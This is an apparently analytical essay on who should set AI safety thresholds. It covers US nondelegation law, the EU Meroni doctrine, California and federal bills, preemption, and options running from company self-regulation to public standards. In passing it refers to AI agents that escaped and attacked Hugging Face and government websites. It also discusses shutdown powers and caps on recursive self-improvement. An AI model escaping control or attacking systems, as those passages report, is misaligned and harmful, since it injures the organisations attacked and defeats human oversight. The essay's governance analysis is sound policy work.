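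Congress tried again with a law under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). *The Fifth Circuit's Holding in National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association* (2025) explains that the boards were acceptable because they aided the commission and worked under its surveillance. Courts still allow a private body to exercise federal power only if it is subordinate to an agency that supervises it.

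Recent horseracing cases show how much supervision a private rule-writer needs. In 2020 Congress gave a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and track safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's policy. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled in 2022 that this put the private body above the agency. Congress then let the FTC cancel, add to or modify the rules, and three appeals courts have accepted the amended version.

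Federal appeals courts still disagree about enforcement. Writing for the Fifth Circuit on 11 June, Judge Duncan (2026) held in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority cannot search, fine or sue people without the FTC's approval. The Sixth Circuit had upheld the law again in December 2025. Judges who accept the enforcement powers point out that the FTC can review any penalty afterwards and write rules on how the Authority uses its powers.

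The Supreme Court decided *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) between those two rulings and the earlier ones. The case concerned the fees that phone companies pay to subsidize service in poor and rural areas. A private company estimates how much money the program needs, but the Federal Communications Commission decides what the phone companies pay. The Court treated the private company as an adviser and upheld the scheme. It also told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider the horseracing case in light of that decision, and the Fifth Circuit reached the same result.

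In September 2026 a racetrack company had a petition pending at the Supreme Court on a related question, whether the Constitution's rules for appointing federal officers apply to the horseracing Authority. Supreme Court Report, a site that tracks the docket, estimated a 28 percent chance that the Court would hear the case, compared with about 4 percent for a typical petition. Until the Court settles the matter, a careful drafter would aim to meet the Fifth Circuit's stricter standard.

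### Licensed verifiers and company frameworks

A federal law on AI verifiers would have to pass this test. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would make the largest developers hire a federally licensed verifier. The verifier would inspect unredacted records, judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate and recommend changes, but it could not fine a developer or stop a release. The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who had opted in, would sue for penalties. If the verifier found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

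That would probably satisfy even the Fifth Circuit. The verifier's right to inspect comes closest to the powers that court rejected, but a verifier denied access would still need the attorney general to enforce that right.

The bill's standard for adequate safeguards is very broad. The safeguards must ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide its use, and courts rarely find one missing. In June 2026 the Supreme Court turned down a chance to modify or replace that test, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law*. The greater danger is that a private verifier will decide what "outweigh" means. The bill guards against this by having a Commerce Department official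 write the rules for verifiers and letting that official order a second assessment.

The federal doctrine does not directly govern delegations by states, which are subject to their own constitutions. California's courts ask whether the legislature settled the basic policy and provided safeguards against abuse. SB 813 should meet this test easily, because no developer has to obey a verifier it hasn't hired. AB 1405 is slightly more open to challenge, because it requires auditors to follow industry standards that private bodies can later change.

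The California Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement in *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968). A proposed measure in the city of Alhambra tied firefighters' pay to Los Angeles rates, which Alhambra did not control. The court reasoned that Los Angeles had no more reason to overpay firefighters than Alhambra did, so its self-interest would protect Alhambra's taxpayers. A drafter who wants to adopt a private AI standard could similarly ask whether the body that writes it loses money when the standard is too lax.

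SB 53 does worse on that question, because a developer that sets its own thresholds gains from setting them high. But the law avoids the problem in *Carter* because each framework binds only the company that wrote it, and a public official enforces it. If California instead made every developer meet one company's thresholds, including any later changes, that company would have power over its competitors, much as the coal producers did. The state could avoid this by adopting a fixed version of the thresholds and reviewing each change itself.

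Agencies can also give outsiders drafting work that the legislature never mentioned. In *Public Laws and Private Lawmakers*, Brown (2016) describes how two private lawyers and a scientist first drafted the Obama administration's plan to cut power plant emissions. She argues that the nondelegation doctrine covers what Congress gives away but misses what agencies then pass on. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2004 that an agency cannot pass its decisions to outsiders without permission from Congress, but an official can still sign a text that a consultant wrote. If former staff of a developer drafted the federal requirements for safety frameworks, the formal grant of authority would still look entirely public.

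### The Meroni doctrine and the EU Code

The EU's limit on delegation comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let private bodies run a fund that evened out the price of scrap metal. An Italian steel company challenged a bill from the fund and won. The Court of Justice held that a European institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, whose use it can check against objective criteria. It may not delegate wide discretion over policy or powers it does not have itself.

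The court relaxed this in 2014, when it let an EU agency ban certain short sales in emergencies. That agency was a public body acting under detailed conditions, so the case gives less support for empowering a private one.

The Code of Practice passes the *Meroni* test because its chairs had no power to decide anything. The Commission would face a *Meroni* problem only if it treated the Code as conclusive and stopped judging for itself whether signatories obey the AI Act. Similarly, the Commission can take a developer's framework as evidence, but it can't let the developer decide whether it has obeyed the law.

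Harmonised standards carry more risk because a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. The Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott* (2016) that such standards form part of EU law, partly because the Commission requests and supervises them. A standards committee could safely specify how to measure whether a model helps with a cyberattack. If it also decided how much help was acceptable, it would be making the kind of policy choice that *Meroni* reserves for public institutions.

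### Federal efforts to override state laws

Preemption is the power of federal law to displace state law. As of early December 2026, Congress had not preempted state laws on frontier AI, so the grants of authority made by California, New York and Illinois remained in effect.

Opponents of state AI laws have tried to limit them through Congress, the courts and federal agencies. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a larger package, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the executive branch's later actions. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some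 broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's.

None of these is a statute. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel a state law this way. Legally, that is right, because an order to the Justice Department does not bind a state and a policy statement is weaker than a regulation. But pressure can still lead a state to change its law. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's broad AI law, and in May the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled. Colorado had its own doubts about the law, so the lawsuits may not have been the main reason.

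One of several proposals in Congress, a Senate draft, would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026) and will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January.

The July text would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The word "new" means people could dispute whether the clause covers existing duties, but "enforce" suggests that it does.

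A federal requirement with more public control would then replace the three states' requirements to write a framework. A Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which no official does under SB 53, and large developers would need an annual audit. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. SB 813 might survive because it imposes no duties on developers, though its verifiers could struggle to compete with federally licensed ones for clients. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue too, since the bill preserves general laws that don't single out AI developers.

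Trahan's updated summary of 19 November instead proposes what she calls "floor preemption". The federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Someone would have to decide which state laws are weaker, and a law with lower penalties but wider incident reporting, for example, is weaker in one respect and stronger in another. The next House will have a Democratic majority, which makes floor preemption more likely to pass there, but the Senate and the president would also have to agree.

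If Congress does act, it could end all three states' grants of authority with a single law, so a developer that wants to escape a legal duty to have a framework has more to gain from lobbying Congress than California's legislature.

### The democratic objection

*Carter* and *Meroni* mainly protect businesses from rules that other businesses write or apply. They do little for someone who would be hurt by a rule that is too lenient. The democratic objection to private rule-making is about those people:

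1. A capability threshold helps decide how much risk the public must bear.
2. People who must bear a serious risk should have some control over who sets its limit.
3. The people at risk from frontier AI did not choose the developers or their evaluators, and cannot remove them.
4. Developers, and verifiers that depend on their business, often gain from lenient limits.
5. So private bodies lack the right to set these limits, and will tend to set them too leniently.

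The third and fourth premises support different halves of the conclusion. A disinterested committee of scientists would have little reason to be lenient, but nobody would have elected it. An elected legislature has the right to decide, but lobbyists may persuade it to pass a lenient rule.

Suppose holding back a model would cost its developer $500 million, while releasing it carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that costs other people $10 trillion. Other people's expected loss is $1 billion. If the developer is worth $1 trillion and would lose everything in the disaster, its own expected loss is only $100 million. Releasing the model is therefore in the developer's financial interest, even though the expected harm exceeds the benefit.

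Private authority rests only on the consent of those who adopt the rule, not on that of other people it affects, such as a hospital patient whose records a model might expose.

Lawsuits could give that patient some influence, but the FRONTIER Act would limit them. It would make licensed verifiers immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. The exception covers death or serious physical injury, and the victim must prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Immunity may be necessary to get anyone to do the job, but it also means that the official who licenses a merely careless verifier could hold it accountable, while the people it harmed could not.

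### Replies from expertise, speed and consent

Developers' best-known defense is that they understand their models better than officials do. Officials who can't interpret the tests might set a threshold that blocks a harmless model and passes a dangerous one. This is a strong reason to let developers and evaluators propose rules and run tests, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much danger is acceptable. Knowing that a model raises the risk of an attack by 2 percent doesn't settle whether its benefits justify that risk. Under the arrangement in *Adkins*, private experts propose rules and a public body decides whether to adopt them. This works only if the public body knows enough to reject a bad proposal, and the Federal Aviation Administration didn't know enough about the 737 MAX's software to do so.

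The need for speed is a stronger argument against statutes than against approval by a public agency. The FTC has 60 days to approve or reject a horseracing rule, and a similar deadline would work for a threshold that changes once a year. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026, so an agency with 60 days to review each version would have been reviewing one almost constantly. The agency could instead approve changes to the main thresholds in advance and check other changes afterwards.

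The objection has a more direct answer where a state has delegated the task. Voters elected the legislators who delegated it and who can take it back. People at risk therefore have some control over a private verifier in California, even if they have never heard of it. This control is indirect, like voters' control over a central bank.

This reply applies only to the authority that legislators delegated. California's legislators agreed that developers should have thresholds but never voted on where to set them. The legislators also answer only to Californians, although a model released in San Francisco could harm people in Lagos or Manila who had no vote.

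Entrepreneurial rules cannot be defended by appeal to delegated authority, because no legislature granted the task. Voters therefore cannot trace the rules back to anyone they elected, and there is no grant to withdraw. It is hard to tell whether a legislature that leaves companies alone is consenting to their rules. It could pass a law at any time, but its members may be deadlocked or unaware of the rules.

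Entrepreneurial rules have a different defense. A company doesn't need democratic approval to be more careful than the law requires, and if the alternative to a voluntary threshold is no threshold, the people at risk are better off with it. This justifies adopting the threshold, but it doesn't give the company the right to decide that the threshold is enough. The democratic objection is therefore strongest when a developer offers its own framework as a reason for legislators not to write a rule.

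### Rating AI governance against standards of legitimate authority

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, turns complaints like these into a test. He applies six requirements for legitimate authority, drawn from political theory, to each of six arrangements. He uses "legitimacy" to mean justifying decisions in terms that the people they bind could reasonably accept. Accountability means answering to an independent body that can impose consequences. Corrigibility means that outsiders can correct or halt the AI system, and non-domination means that affected people can contest decisions. Subsidiarity means making decisions at the lowest level that can handle them, and resilience means that one failure doesn't cause everything to fail.

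Four of his cases are the most relevant here:

| Requirement | US regulation of medical AI | EU AI Act | UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary company commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strong | Strained | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Strong | Adequate | Failing | Strained |
| Non-domination | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Failing |
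| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

The company commitments, including those made at the White House and Seoul, receive the worst ratings. The British institute, although public, fails on corrigibility because it cannot make a developer change a model or stop its release. Rost considers the EU's AI Act the most democratically authorized AI regulation in the world, yet rates its legitimacy as strained, partly because it leaves value judgments to standards bodies that voters did not authorize.

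He gave all 36 ratings himself, using his own framework, and offers the results as hypotheses for others to check. Some of the ratings already look dated. He failed the companies on accountability because they reported on themselves and no outside body could impose consequences. Since then, METR has worked inside Anthropic and California has sued OpenAI over its safety assurances, so another rater might now choose "strained". The failing grade for non-domination is harder to dispute, since the public still has no way to overturn a developer's choice of threshold.

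Rost also can't tell why the company commitments do so badly. It may be because they cover the most capable models in his sample, which outsiders find hardest to evaluate, or because they are the weakest institutions. Seeing how a strong regulator handles the same models would help separate the two explanations. The European Commission's handling of OpenAI and Anthropic will be an early test.

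## Deciding which rules the state should write itself

Even if the public should control how much risk it bears from AI, a legislature can't write every safety rule itself. For each rule it has roughly five choices, from the least public control to the most:

1. Leave the rule to companies.
2. Ask companies for commitments.
3. Require each company to write a framework and follow it.
4. License private verifiers to judge companies' models and safeguards.
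5. Have a public authority set the standard.

The threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research is a hard test of all five, because the danger arises inside a company, possibly long before it releases anything. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) makes a similar point about the agents that attacked Hugging Face and government websites. Those models had not been released, so a law about releases would have come too late.

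### Leaving the rule to companies, or asking for promises

Leaving a rule to companies makes sense when nobody yet knows what the rule should be. Companies can try a rule and change it within weeks if it doesn't work, while the state does little beyond enforcing its general laws, such as those on misleading statements. This approach suits safeguards that also protect the company, such as security against theft. It is failing if companies loosen a rule just before it would become a burden to them. One such change, like Anthropic's removal of its lower research threshold in February 2026, may be innocent, but it would be hard to excuse if several developers made the same change.

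Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that competition will keep companies careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned in September that commercial incentives can set off a "race to the bottom". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees about the race but objects to trusting the industry to police itself, and points out that Amodei's company is winning it.

A government needs little more than a venue and a text to ask for commitments, and it can reach companies that its laws don't. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six AI companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms more critically: "Press ahead, project optimism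 and police yourselves." The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it does, the voluntary version will have served as a useful draft. But companies had already promised outside testing at the White House in 2023, and if a government has to keep asking for the same commitment, companies are probably not fulfilling it.

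A government that relies on promises also needs experts who can tell whether companies keep them. Britain has such experts in its AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British members of Parliament, calls AISI's work invaluable but warns that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that a company will act when AISI considers a model less safe than the company does.

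### Requiring frameworks in order to learn

Ziosi and colleagues defend the third choice, which California made in SB 53, as a way to gather evidence. They say the speed of change in AI creates an "evidence dilemma" for governments, since acting early may lock in a policy that doesn't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 offers a middle course, because legislators can use what companies disclose, once public bodies have checked it, to write better laws. They call the law a critical first step and say more should follow.

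This is a good argument for starting with frameworks. The state would need only people who can read them critically and prosecutors willing to sue, though even these people are hard to keep. One of the report's writers has since moved to the California office that receives developers' incident reports, but another has joined Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on the report, is now at OpenAI.

The argument also depends on the evidence reaching the state, and the record so far is poor. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* traces public knowledge of the recent incidents to independent researchers, government evaluators, and disclosures by AI companies and the companies their agents breached. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but California's did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent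 investigation. A law meant to generate evidence isn't working if officials keep learning about the most important failures from the news. The remedy may simply be wider reporting duties, which Ziosi and colleagues also favor.

### Licensing verifiers

Licensed verifiers let a state examine far more models than its own staff could. Hadfield wants to require developers to hire one, while Ball prefers to make it voluntary. Under either approach, officials must be able to judge the verifiers' work. That condition mattered most in the older cases of delegation.

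If almost every model passes, the models may be safe or the verifiers may be lenient. It would help to know whether developers tend to change verifiers after a harsh report, and whether the state gets the same results as the verifiers when it retests a few models itself. California can't learn either until it has designated some verifiers under SB 813.

### California's proposal for public standards

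On 18 November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency released a report that goes much further than SB 53. The Governor of California had ordered it in September, after the escapes, and the order revived the idea of a "kill switch" from the bill he vetoed in 2024, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The agency recommends four main changes:

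- **Baseline standards.** The state, not the companies, would set minimum standards for all AI companies.
- **Independent oversight.** Companies would have to undergo outside testing while they train, develop and deploy a model.
- **Emergency shutdown.** Companies would need verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
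- **A cap on recursive self-improvement.** The state could limit the development and use of AI that designs its own successor without human input.

The legislature has not passed any of these recommendations. Newsom leaves office in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. Becerra says that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Supporters describe the proposal differently. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says the report includes a ban on recursive self-improvement, while the governor's office describes a power to cap it. A ban would be written into the statute, whereas a power to cap would let officials decide when to use it and how strict to be.

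The case for a public standard is strongest where a company's mistake would mostly hurt other people. The British committee similarly concludes that decisions about acceptable risk must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament. It lists missing risk thresholds first among ten gaps in British policy. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a single British AI regulator with the power to enforce its rules.

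A public standard also demands the most of the state, which needs people who can write a test, notice when it is out of date and defend it in court. A standard is out of date if every new model passes a test that experts no longer trust, or if the agency grants exemptions so often that they become the rule in practice. For an emergency shutdown, the state needs people with this expertise within hours, because officials who act on a false alarm could cut off hospitals and businesses that depend on the model. The shutdown power could also be too drastic to use, much like the power to revoke a verifier's license.

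The reports from Carnegie and California came out eight days apart and conflict less than they seem to. Carnegie's approach is meant to produce evidence for stronger laws, and California's officials think a year of incidents has produced enough evidence to act on.

### One threshold under all five choices

Suppose, as in Anthropic's policy, that a developer must take extra precautions once AI progress reaches double its normal rate.

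| Choice | Who sets the threshold | Who can move it | Who would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it to companies | Each company | That company | Its staff and any evaluators it invites |
| Ask for commitments | Each company, at a government's request | That company, perhaps after giving reasons | The same people, and a public institute if the company lets it in |
| Require frameworks | Each company, if the law names the subject | That company, if it publishes the change | Also state officials, through reports and whistleblowers |
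| License verifiers | A verifier, within any limits the state sets | The verifier, or the company by switching to another | The verifier, if it can see research records |
| Set a public standard | A legislature or agency | The same body | Public inspectors, or verifiers that the law requires |

Suppose a developer has reached 1.9 times its normal rate and wants to raise the threshold to 3. If it sets the threshold itself, it can publish a new policy the same day. Under a commitment like Seoul's, it must also explain the change publicly, and a law like SB 53 gives it 30 days to do so. If a licensed verifier sets the threshold, the developer must persuade the verifier or find one that will agree. Under a public standard, it would have to persuade the state, which it can't replace.

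SB 53 might not cover this threshold, because a model that only speeds up research does none of the things that the law's definition of catastrophic risk requires. A developer must describe how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, but it could probably do that without mentioning the pace of its research. Legislators who want frameworks to include the threshold would have to name it in the law.

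A public authority would have to decide what counts as a normal rate of progress across companies, a problem that a single company can ignore. Suppose Developer A's models usually grow ninefold in effective scale each year and Developer B's grow fourfold. If the law required precautions when a company reached double its own normal rate, A could grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year before it had to take them, about five times as much as B, which could grow 16-fold (4 × 4). If the law instead used A's normal rate for everyone, B could more than triple its own pace without reaching the threshold. The authority would have to decide whether it is more worried about sudden acceleration or sheer speed.

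The threshold also has to leave time for checking. If research at a company could go from 1.4 to 2 times the normal rate in six months, and an agency needs six months to verify the figures, the agency has to start checking at 1.4. A sensible public rule might therefore have two levels, a lower one at which the company must open its records and a higher one at which it must take precautions.

California's cap would also need a careful definition, because if it applied only to AI that designs its successor "without human input", a company could avoid it by having one employee approve each design. A limit on the pace of progress would be harder to avoid, but it would require the commercially sensitive evidence that Anthropic has kept out of METR's public reports.

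### Starting with principles and moving to rules

How specific a requirement should be is a separate question from how much public control there should be over it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", from rules, such as a duty to test models by a named protocol. Rules are easier to enforce than principles and give developers more certainty about what is required, but they go out of date faster and encourage box-ticking.

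Their advice is to start mostly with principles, have regulators and outside parties watch closely how developers follow them, and urgently build up the regulators' expertise. The requirements should then become more specific over time. The argument rests on seven assumptions:

1. The risks are poorly understood and changing fast.
2. Many safety practices are still new.
3. Developers are best placed to invent better ones.
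4. Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
5. Regulators lack expertise and information.
6. Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
7. Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

Schuett and colleagues accept that someone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules from the start. The second assumption has probably weakened most since 2024. Outside evaluators have worked inside several developers, and governments have some experience with deadlines for reporting incidents, so specific rules on access and reporting look feasible. It looks too early to set a fixed research threshold, since Anthropic changed its own version repeatedly in 2026.

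That threshold could become more specific in stages. A law might first bar developers from letting AI speed up their research beyond the pace they can oversee, and let a regulator reject a company's plan for complying. Next it might require every developer to measure the pace of its research in the same way and report it every three months. Once the regulator had learned from several companies' reports which measures worked, it could set a numerical limit.

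SB 53 leaves out the first stage, since it contains no general duty to keep risk acceptable. Schuett and colleagues want more public control than SB 53 provides, even at the beginning.

The main danger in their plan is that a government starts with principles and never writes specific rules. The North American grid had voluntary guidance on cold weather for ten years before a deadly freeze led to a mandatory standard. A law could guard against this by setting a deadline for the first specific rules, as the EU did for its Code of Practice.

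### Amodei's proposals for legislation

In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory government testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the company had supported state transparency laws but no longer thought transparency was enough, given how fast AI was advancing.

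In his November essay Amodei sets out five principles for a law:

- Developers must assess the risks of their models.
- Models undergo testing, and developers undergo audits.
- Evaluators work inside developers with access like an employee's.
- Speed limits prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- Governments and industry pace progress at the frontier.

Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his view that a federal law should mostly set minimum requirements that states can add to, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits when it fails to take reasonable care. In June, Anthropic had been willing to let Congress override state safety laws if the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's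 own proposal, so Amodei's position now leaves states more room to set their own rules.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause mainly because careless competitors would carry on, and a law that bound every American developer would weaken that reason. Such a law might also suit Anthropic commercially, since a speed limit makes it harder for others to catch up with the leader. Someone other than Anthropic should therefore set the limit, though a good rule shouldn't be rejected just because Anthropic would benefit. Mowshowitz supports Amodei on state laws and liability, but he considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate", so he is unlikely to want Congress to copy it.

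### Britain's plan for an international compact

A cap in California or a federal speed limit would not bind developers that stay outside the reach of American law. On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good ends and stays out of the wrong hands.

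Burnham's main worry is recursive self-improvement, which he called a "dangerous tipping point". AISI had briefed him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The guardrails are principles in Schuett and colleagues' sense and contain no thresholds. That may be wise, because the governments at Seoul could not agree on thresholds. The G20 includes the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, so even a modest agreement there could cover developers that British law can't. But each member would have to choose how to apply it at home, and one might pass a law while another asked its companies for promises.

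AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. AISI is a public body, so this would not be private authority, but other countries would still have to be persuaded to follow the standards. A modest first standard for automated research would set a common way to measure how much AI speeds up research and commit governments to warn each other when a developer passes an agreed level. Even this would require someone to examine developers' research records, and Anthropic would probably be more reluctant to show its records to a foreign government than to METR.
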